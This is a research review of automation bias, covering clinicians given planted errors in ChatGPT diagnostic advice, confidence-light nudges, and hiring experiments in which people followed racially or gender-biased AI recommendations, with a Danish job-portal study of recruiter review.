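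Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could open or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation for each case and use conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's public record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

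Under the team's preregistered plan, also called *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
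|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the other three cases is twice the average gap. Under that assumption, and using the unadjusted figures, physicians shown the planted errors would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for the group with error-free advice.

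The 62% includes correct diagnoses by physicians who never opened the recommendation, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught the mistake. The catch rate among those who did open it was probably lower.

### What a group without AI would have shown

Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so it compares good advice with partly bad advice and can't show how either group would have done unaided. If the physicians given partly bad advice would have got 62% of the three altered cases right unaided, the wrong advice did them no harm, and the gap exists only because good advice helped the other group. If they would have got 90% right, the wrong advice caused the whole gap. The results fit either rate, or any rate in between.

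Let H be the number of points by which right advice raises accuracy compared with no AI, and D the number by which wrong advice lowers it. The trial gives a rough figure for H + D, about 29 points for the top diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the tool needs the two numbers separately. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, it improves accuracy overall only if

H × (1−e) > D × e

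With H at 5 and D at 24, the tool does more harm than good if it is wrong more than 17% of the time. With H at 20 and D at 9, it could be wrong in two cases out of three and still do more good than harm.

An earlier trial did include a group without AI. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians working through complex cases scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If access to AI helped the Pakistani physicians equally little, most of the gap between their two groups would come from wrong advice lowering scores. But the two trials used different models, cases and doctors, so the earlier result is only a reason to lean towards that more worrying explanation.

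### A warning light for doubtful advice

The same team then tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with two added cues. The trial again used six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three, and physicians again chose whether to consult the advice.

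Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial record of the same title describes the cues:

1. The top of the advice panel shows how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, to remind the physician that it makes mistakes.
2. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings.
3. The average sets the colour of a traffic light. Red means that it is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it is above that but below 100%, and green that all three models are 100% confident.

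Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The true benefit could therefore be anywhere from barely noticeable to about as large as the loss in the first trial. The two results can't be combined to estimate how much of that loss the cues would undo, because the second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice.

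A red light shows the physician where to spend more effort, but the physician still has to find the right diagnosis. It could also make people doubt a sound recommendation. The 7.6 points are an average over good and bad advice, so they don't show how much the catch rate rose or whether the false override rate also rose. They also don't separate the effects of the two cues. If the accuracy reminder produced most of the improvement, a hospital could get much of the benefit from one line of text, without paying for three models to check every recommendation.

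### When the checking models make the same mistake

Averaging three models only helps if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 wrong recommendations, and each of two outside models wrongly approves 20 of them. Both will approve only about 4 of the 100 if their errors are unrelated, but 20 if they err on exactly the same cases. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text could mislead all of them.

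The physician is then worse off than with no light. A physician with a vague doubt about a recommendation may dismiss that doubt after seeing high confidence scores from three models.

One of the three models that checked GPT-5.1's advice in the trial was GPT-5.1 itself. If GPT-5.1's usual accuracy is 80%, and it gives a recommendation 95% while the two outside models each give it 75%, the average is about 82% and the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's score, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

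Planted errors hide this weakness because they came from the researchers, and neither GPT-5.1 nor the other two models were particularly likely to rate them as correct. In ordinary use, the model's errors are answers it has already rated as likely to be correct. The trial therefore tested the light under favourable conditions. A hospital that wants to use one should first test it on mistakes its own model has made and count how many turn the light red.

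### Earlier experiments with medical images

Concern about wrong advice in medicine predates chatbots. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. They graded each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. There was no real AI. The researchers chose the suggestions, made the first ten correct so that readers would come to trust the system, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

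| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. As in the first Qazi trial, though, nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, and some of the 12 may have been hard to grade anyway.

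A smaller study of a different task fills that gap by measuring the harm from wrong advice against the same people working alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI, which falsely marked some harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when unaided, but only 23% when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced ones stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

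Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Hospitals have long dealt with mistaken human advice, such as when a junior doctor defers to a consultant who is wrong, but one faulty AI model can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals at once.

### Specialists who ignored good advice

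Some clinicians make the opposite mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 139 times out of 1,384 (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times out of 569 (86%). The advice therefore led them to correct 139 errors and make 82 new ones. This is a net gain of 1% over roughly 5,350 decisions, which matches the improvement in accuracy that the researchers report.

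These reviewers were excellent at resisting wrong advice, but mostly because they resisted advice in general. If they had adopted every AI answer, they would have fixed all 1,384 errors and created 569, for a gain of about 15 percentage points. The more experienced they were, the less they relied on the AI, so the experience that seems to protect radiologists from wrong suggestions may also make specialists miss out on correct advice.

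Nurses behaved quite differently in an American pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The study recruited 59 self-identified registered nurses and 9 self-identified physicians. Each participant saw 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether they had been right. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong.

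Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A hospital whose staff report healthy scepticism about AI in a survey therefore can't assume that they will act on it.

By the inequality at the start of this report, rejecting recommendations at these rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time. The true threshold is uncertain. The researchers counted 50 answers that ran out of time as rejections, and excluding those lowers the threshold to about 21%. But a nurse who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, which raises it.

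Either of two differences between the studies could explain the large gap between the groups. The dermatologists were specialists doing their own job, while the nurses were judging diagnoses they don't normally make. The dermatologists also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Comparing two separate studies can't show which difference was responsible.

### Whether training helps

The first Qazi trial can't show that AI training doesn't work, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. All 44 physicians had done the course, and as Sánchez points out, a trial of training needs an untrained group. Perhaps untrained physicians would have lost 25 points instead of 14. The result does show that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors safe from wrong advice, which is important for any hospital that lists "staff training" as its main safeguard.

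Practice with feedback didn't obviously help either. In the nurse study, participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost points accordingly. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and the average acceptance rate across all wrong recommendations was 50%. The later cases may have been harder, but participants showed no sign of learning to spot errors over one session.

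There is better evidence that clinical training protects against wrong AI advice than that AI training does. In addition to the mammogram and aneurysm studies, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found much lower odds of automation bias among the more senior of 20 radiology residents. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians on a tool that reads case notes and suggests whether a child has autism. When the tool was wrong, trainees got 0% of cases right (none of four decisions) and fully trained clinicians got 67% (four of six), so the comparison rests on only ten decisions. Confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong, so it would not have warned the trainees of their errors.

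This gives hospitals a difficult choice, because the staff who stand to gain most from decision support often know the least about the problem and are the least able to tell when the support is wrong.

### Explanations

The best-known test of image-based explanations was a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that the explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following it. Such explanations typically highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the software, which in theory lets the reviewer check its reasons. But a highlighted patch of lung can look like evidence of disease even when the software has misread it.

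Written explanations look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different form of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting errors, which makes this a more natural test than most.

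Showing physicians the model's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The plain answer and the list had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

The researchers' figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer, so the reasoning didn't help them reject these errors. It mainly seems to have made them readier to accept correct diagnoses, and the diagnoses were also correct more often in that format (80% against 75%). In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although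 another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still found one.

When the list put a wrong diagnosis first and gave a wrong explanation, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to keep an open mind, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so readers stop thinking about what isn't on it.

Explanations can be worth having because they can persuade clinicians to accept good advice, which the dermatologists did too rarely. But there is little evidence that explanations help clinicians catch more wrong advice, and a hospital should test the exact format it plans to use.

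### Confidence signals and accountability

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several remedies after the mammogram study. They included showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. The study did not test these remedies.

The traffic light comes closest to testing the first. Unlike most remedies, it has randomised evidence behind it, though only from one trial of 72 people. Its value in practice will depend on how often each colour appears. Green requires perfect confidence from three models, so it may be rare, and most sound recommendations would then be orange. If a tool shows orange nearly all day, staff will learn to ignore it, much as ward doctors learn to dismiss sepsis alerts.

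### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A reviewer who has already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's. The dermatology study shows that AI advice is less likely to mislead people who commit to an answer first, but also less likely to help them. *Beyond AI advice*, the comparison of two decision arrangements described earlier, found the same pattern. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect when they saw them afterwards.

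The dermatology study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much of the dermatologists' resistance came from judging the case before seeing that answer. Judging first makes most sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice, or where the reviewer is better than the tool. Where the tool is better, judging first could easily increase errors.

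Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice has the separate advantage of creating a record. Küper and colleagues could count the 139 errors fixed and the 82 created only because they had everyone's first answer. A hospital that stores only the final decision can't tell whether a nurse who agreed with the software had reached the same view independently. At the triage desk, a first judgement is a single digit from 1 to 5, so recording it would take seconds.

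The record should include the reason for any change. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed the grade, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents who respond to an overlooked finding look at the image again, but changes based on trust may involve no further checking.

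### From written cases to a busy ward

Together, these experiments are good evidence that competent clinicians will often follow wrong advice they could have caught, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen in any particular hospital.

Errors were far more common in these trials than they would be in a tool worth buying. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the affected group of the first Qazi trial, and slightly more than half were wrong in the nurse study. Frequent errors give people good reason to stay alert. If the software on a ward is wrong once in fifty cases, a doctor might go a whole shift without seeing an error, so doctors could well catch a smaller share of errors there than in the experiments. The physicians in Pakistan also had over 12 uninterrupted minutes per case, while a triage nurse may have three.

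Other differences, though, suggest that clinicians may catch more wrong advice at work than in these trials. A written case contains only the facts its writer chose, and participants can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague. At work, a doctor also has a second chance to notice a mistake if the patient gets worse on the wrong treatment. A careless answer to a written case harms nobody, so participants may not try as hard as they would with real patients.

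Field evidence is too thin to show which of these matters most. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, about 42% of harmful recommendations did not reach the patient record, not far from the 50% that participants in the nurse study rejected. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained software to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and the software did little better than chance. This is weak evidence against wholesale copying, because physicians who mostly ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. It also doesn't show what physicians would have done with a dangerous recommendation.

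Simulation can make experiments more like real ward work without putting patients at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed its data and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six simulated sepsis patients while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. A hospital could run a similar exercise with its own staff and software, adding the usual interruptions and including only occasional AI errors.

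Even a realistic simulation lasts only a few hours, but reliance on AI may grow over months. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, reviewers may gradually lose the skill they need to notice the software's mistakes.

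## An experiment on résumé screening with racially biased recommendations

The clinicians in those trials could in principle have caught every planted error, because each error concerned a particular patient. A biased hiring tool can do harm even when no single recommendation is wrong. If two applicants are equally good, recommending either is defensible, but recommending the white applicant in nearly every such pair is discriminatory.

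In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct this kind of bias. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios that 528 of them completed.

### How the experiment worked

The scenarios covered 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read a short job description and five résumés, then chose three applicants to interview.

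Two of the applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers signalled race through names, such as Gary O'Brien, and membership of groups, such as an Asian student union. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers used the ones that 40 other people had rated as most similar in quality. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person.

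Anyone choosing three from four equally good applicants must pick either two white men and one non-white man or the reverse. Without bias, each result should occur about half the time.

Participants screened for the first job without help. For the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross beside each applicant, which they believed came from an AI model. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves, and showed the following three kinds in random order:

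- *Neutral*: one white and one non-white applicant got a tick.
- *Moderately biased*: the ticks favoured one group about as often as real models do.
- *Severely biased*: both applicants from one group got a tick, and neither from the other.

To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers ran the same work histories, with names and affiliations that suggested different races, through three language models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. White names significantly outnumbered Black names among the top 10% of matches in 92% of tests. On average, about three-quarters of the top matches had white names, so the moderately biased advice favoured white applicants at about that rate. Other participants saw the same bias reversed. Commercial hiring tools may be more or less biased than these three models.

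### What people chose

The table shows how often the advice favoured white applicants, and how often people then gave them two of the three places.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
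| Moderate, against white applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against white applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, people chose white and non-white applicants at roughly equal rates. For low-paid jobs, they chose white applicants 41% of the time with no advice, which was not significantly different from the 54% with neutral advice.

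When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices matched it so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between the two. But the evidence that moderate bias changed people's choices is weaker than the table suggests. For low-paid jobs, for example, the rise from 54% with neutral advice to 70% could be due to chance. The effect of severe bias was far too large to be due to chance. People resisted severely biased advice a little, favouring the other group in roughly 10% to 15% of scenarios.

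Participants had to choose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always chose at least one man from each group. The 90% is therefore not the share of chosen applicants who were white. For well-paid jobs with severe bias towards white applicants, the figures imply that about 95% of the white applicants and 55% of the non-white ones got an interview. With moderate bias in the same direction, the rates were about 88% and 63%. Without bias, both would have been 75%.

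The design also made it easy to follow severely biased recommendations by accident. A participant who accepted both ticked applicants and then added one from the other group, perhaps for balance, still favored the same group as the AI. To reverse that preference, the participant had to drop a ticked applicant and choose both applicants marked with crosses.

### A test of unconscious associations

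Participants took an implicit association test either before or after screening. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and faces into paired categories. A person who is faster when white faces and words such as "competent" are sorted with the same key is thought to associate the two. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening favoured Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs about 13% more than those who took it afterwards.

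The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced that bias dropped 13%, which overstates the result. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on the overall pattern of choices, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The 13% also averages over scenarios with every kind of advice, including none, so it doesn't show that taking a test about race helped people resist a biased AI. The test may simply have led some participants to guess what the study was about.

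The test also did not help every minority group in the same way. Among people comparing white and Asian applicants, the main change was that they favoured Asian applicants about 13% less for low-paid jobs. This made their choices less stereotypical but did not help Asian applicants who wanted those jobs.

### People who thought the advice was poor

Participants rated the AI's advice after screening, and those who called it poor had still been influenced by it. When severely biased advice favoured non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants than they were without AI.

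People who said the advice had not been important to them were more selective about following it. Their choices changed by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white men recommended for well-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find a familiar bias easier to spot. Some participants may also have worried about looking prejudiced, which would make them resist a preference for white men in well-paid jobs more than a preference for non-white men.

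These were exploratory comparisons between people who chose their own ratings, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the results are consistent with the behaviour of the nurses who often accepted wrong recommendations despite distrusting them.

### Why checking one case at a time misses group bias

Lead author Kyra Wilson told the university that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Participants had very little chance of finding moderate bias obvious, because each saw only one scenario with moderately biased advice. That is not enough to tell whether a tool favours white applicants three-quarters of the time or half the time.

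Even severe bias would have been hard to recognise, because an unbiased tool would also sometimes recommend two white applicants. If it picked two people at random from four equally good applicants, two white and two non-white, there would be six possible pairs. One pair is all white and one is all non-white, so the tool would pick two people of the same race a third of the time.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives an example with slightly larger numbers. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and three of the women and four of the men get interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as numerical evidence of unfairness, but seven interviews can't be divided more evenly than three and four. If 100 women and 100 men applied, and 30 of the women and 40 of the men got interviews, a gap at least that large would still arise about 18% of the time if sex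 played no part. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, and interviews for 300 of the women and 400 of the men, it would arise less than once in 100,000 times.

A recruiter who handles a few vacancies may never see enough applicants to tell bias from chance. If 50 recruiters split the decisions, all of them can review carefully and honestly while the employer as a whole discriminates. Recruiters who see only the shortlist can't calculate selection rates, because they don't know who was left out. And if the employer hides names to prevent human prejudice, recruiters may not know which group an applicant belongs to.

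The catch rate doesn't help here either, because in this experiment no recommendation of a qualified applicant was wrong on its own. Even a reviewer who knew the tool favoured white men would not know which recommendations to override.

Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which someone checks individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at results over days or weeks and can have the tool retrained or redesigned. Group fairness is mainly a matter for systemic oversight. An employer can check it by comparing each group's selection rate in the AI's recommendations with its rate after human review. If the gap between groups is the same before and after review, the reviewers have not reduced it, however many individual recommendations they changed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that deciding how large a gap is acceptable often falls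 to the reviewer or a supervisor, and that it is unclear whether they must accept the vendor's definition of fairness.

### How much this shows about real recruiters

The experiment is good evidence that people can pass on an AI's bias without adding their own, but the 90% figure isn't a reliable forecast for an HR department.

Most importantly, participants could follow the AI without choosing worse applicants. The four qualified applicants were about equally good and one had to be left out, so using the AI's ticks to break the tie was a reasonable way to save effort. If the tool had recommended weak white applicants over strong Black ones, participants would have had a reason to disagree, and some surely would have.

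Participants also had no stake in the result, since they received $8.65 whatever they chose, never had to justify a choice to a manager or a rejected applicant, and never learned how a chosen applicant performed. Many had little or no experience of hiring or managing people, although experience had no detectable effect on their choices. The researchers removed the 15% of original scenarios in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, so the results come from the more attentive responses. They also discarded 429 scenarios because of an error in the neutral and moderately biased recommendations.

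The experiment found no bias when people worked without AI, which may not be true at every employer. But human judgement can be fairer than software in practice too. Kaya and Bogers found that Danish recruiters searching by hand produced more gender-balanced lists than the AI did.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these weaknesses. In this study, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

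The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen could show plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI's recommendations as the fair AI's.

The professionals followed neither very much. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. In the American experiment, by contrast, participants nearly copied the AI. The results may differ because these applicants varied in education, age and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing.

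But this weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. They favoured women without AI and men with the generic AI. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. So even if an employer's reviewers often disagree with the software, its bias could still change the overall result.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described problems that neither pay nor experience had solved. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases. This makes sense because the data would show them patterns they can't see in individual cases,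 but the experiment did not test the recommendation.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

In an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to test how the quality of a hiring tool affects the attention they pay. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to pick everyone above a certain level of mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a known right answer.

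The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three tools or none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. For the first 12 applications, the recruiters learned whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application compared with no tool |
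|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 10 seconds more |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | 1.4 seconds less |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 1.4 seconds less |

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that good software gives people less reason to make an effort. In his mathematical model, a recruiter who sees the AI's output checks an application only if the remaining chance of a mistake outweighs the effort of checking. The recruiter checks every application when the tool is useless, but improving the tool can lead them to stop checking cases that it still sometimes gets wrong, so the combined accuracy of recruiter and tool can fall.

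The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, but recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Getting recruiters to make more effort is worth much less when their effort is that unreliable.

The results support the explanation only partly. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls them "clear and striking", but recruiters with the weaker tool were one point more accurate than those with the stronger tool, a difference that could easily be chance. The weaker tool's advantage was larger on a score that also factored in recruiters' confidence, but was still only borderline significant.

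The difference in time is much more convincing, but it arose because recruiters with the weaker tool slowed down. Those with the stronger tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool. Knowing that their tool was unreliable seems to have made recruiters work harder, which is a little different from a good tool making them lazy. Most of the weaker tool's benefit came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to think for themselves. With the near-perfect tool, this willingness hurt them because they overrode correct recommendations.

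Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also notes that one tool was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well". This wording could have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

Collins's main objection is that the recruiters with the stronger tool did not defer to it enough. In 1,000 decisions, that tool would make about 150 mistakes by itself, but the recruiters who used it made about 256. With the weaker tool, recruiters' overrides fixed about as many mistakes as they created. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

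He is probably right about predicting a maths score, but most employers want more than one measurable skill. Overall accuracy also doesn't reveal bias, since a tool that is right 85% of the time could make most of its mistakes about one group. An employer that removed its recruiters would still need someone to compare the tool's results across groups.

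## Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex can look for other candidates, unlike people in the hiring experiments, who had to choose from the applicants they were given. Kaya and Bogers examined how this affected the balance between women and men. Their data cover 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times.

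The recruiters wrote to people who had put a CV in the portal's database but had not applied for the particular job, and encouraged them to apply. Someone the recruiter overlooks misses the opportunity without ever knowing about it.

### Slate first, then search

1. The recruiter takes a vacancy from a queue. Software has compared the text of the job advert with the CVs in the database, and it shows the 100 best matches, called the slate.
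2. The recruiter looks through some or all of the slate, or skips it. Recruiters reviewed the slate for 37,070 of the vacancies and skipped it for 21,695.
3. The recruiter searches the database by hand, using keywords and filters such as location, education and salary. This search engine has no AI features.
4. The recruiter shortlists people from the slate, the search or both, and usually contacts them all at the end. Jobindex asks for 15 to 25 people per vacancy.

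The search results hide each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021, so that recruiters would not take it into account. To measure gender balance, the researchers used the gender that earlier users had reported and inferred other users' gender from their first names. When they tested the inference on people whose gender they knew, it was almost always right, but it could not infer a gender for 5.5% of them.

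### Conditional demographic parity

The study's measure of fairness is conditional demographic parity, which holds when qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection. The researchers express it as a ratio:

share of qualified women selected ÷ share of qualified men selected

A ratio of 1 is parity, and a ratio below 1 means women are under-represented. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a gap becomes a concern, though it has no special standing in Denmark.

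The choice of measure came from 40 interviews with recruiters, other Jobindex staff, job seekers and employers. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) report that most interviewees put qualifications first, and many then wanted the shortlist to resemble the pool it came from. One interviewee imagined a database with 25 qualified candidates, five of them women. If a recruiter contacts two of the five women and eight of the 20 men, both rates are 40% and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, although 80% of those contacted are men. If the recruiter contacts one woman and nine men, the rates are 20% and 45%, and the ratio falls to 0.44.

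The measure doesn't test whether the definition of "qualified" is fair. If an employer requires a kind of experience that women have had less chance to get, the outcome can be unfair even when the ratio is 1, as the interview paper acknowledges.

A bigger problem is that the study's main figures compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was online that month, rather than with the qualified candidates, which makes the measure ordinary demographic parity. If the 25 qualified people belong to a database of 100 women and 100 men, the recruiter who contacted two women and eight men scores 2% ÷ 8%, or 0.25, despite having treated qualified women and men identically. A ratio below 1 could therefore just mean that Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men.

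That is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also compared the people contacted in each of 87 job categories with the CVs in the same category, and women were still under-represented among those contacted in 85% of the categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs. It was 1.39 for executives and board members, where men had three-quarters of the CVs. Job category is a crude stand-in for qualifications, but comparing people within a category is much better than comparing them with the whole database.

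### Whom the AI proposed and whom recruiters contacted

The ratios below are averages of the 27 monthly figures. The "top of the slate" is the AI's highest-ranked candidates, equal in number to those the recruiter contacted. It represents who would have been contacted if the software had sent the messages itself.

| Group of candidates | Vacancies | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI slate | All | 0.642 |
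| Top of the AI slate | All | 0.699 |
| Contacted after manual search alone | Slate skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the slate | Slate reviewed | 0.791 |
| Contacted from the search after the review | Slate reviewed | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted, from slate and search | Slate reviewed | 0.854 |

If the database held equal numbers of women and men, the software on its own would have contacted 70 women for every 100 men. Recruiters searching by hand would have contacted 81, and those who reviewed the slate and then searched would have contacted 85. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software learned its bias toward men from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

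Human review made the AI's proposals more balanced. For vacancies where recruiters reviewed the slate, the ratio was 0.710 at the top of the slate and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. But 0.791 is still slightly worse than the ratio for recruiters who ignored the AI. The combined lists were more balanced than those from manual search only because of the search that followed the review. That search also supplied most of the names, since the ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the slate.

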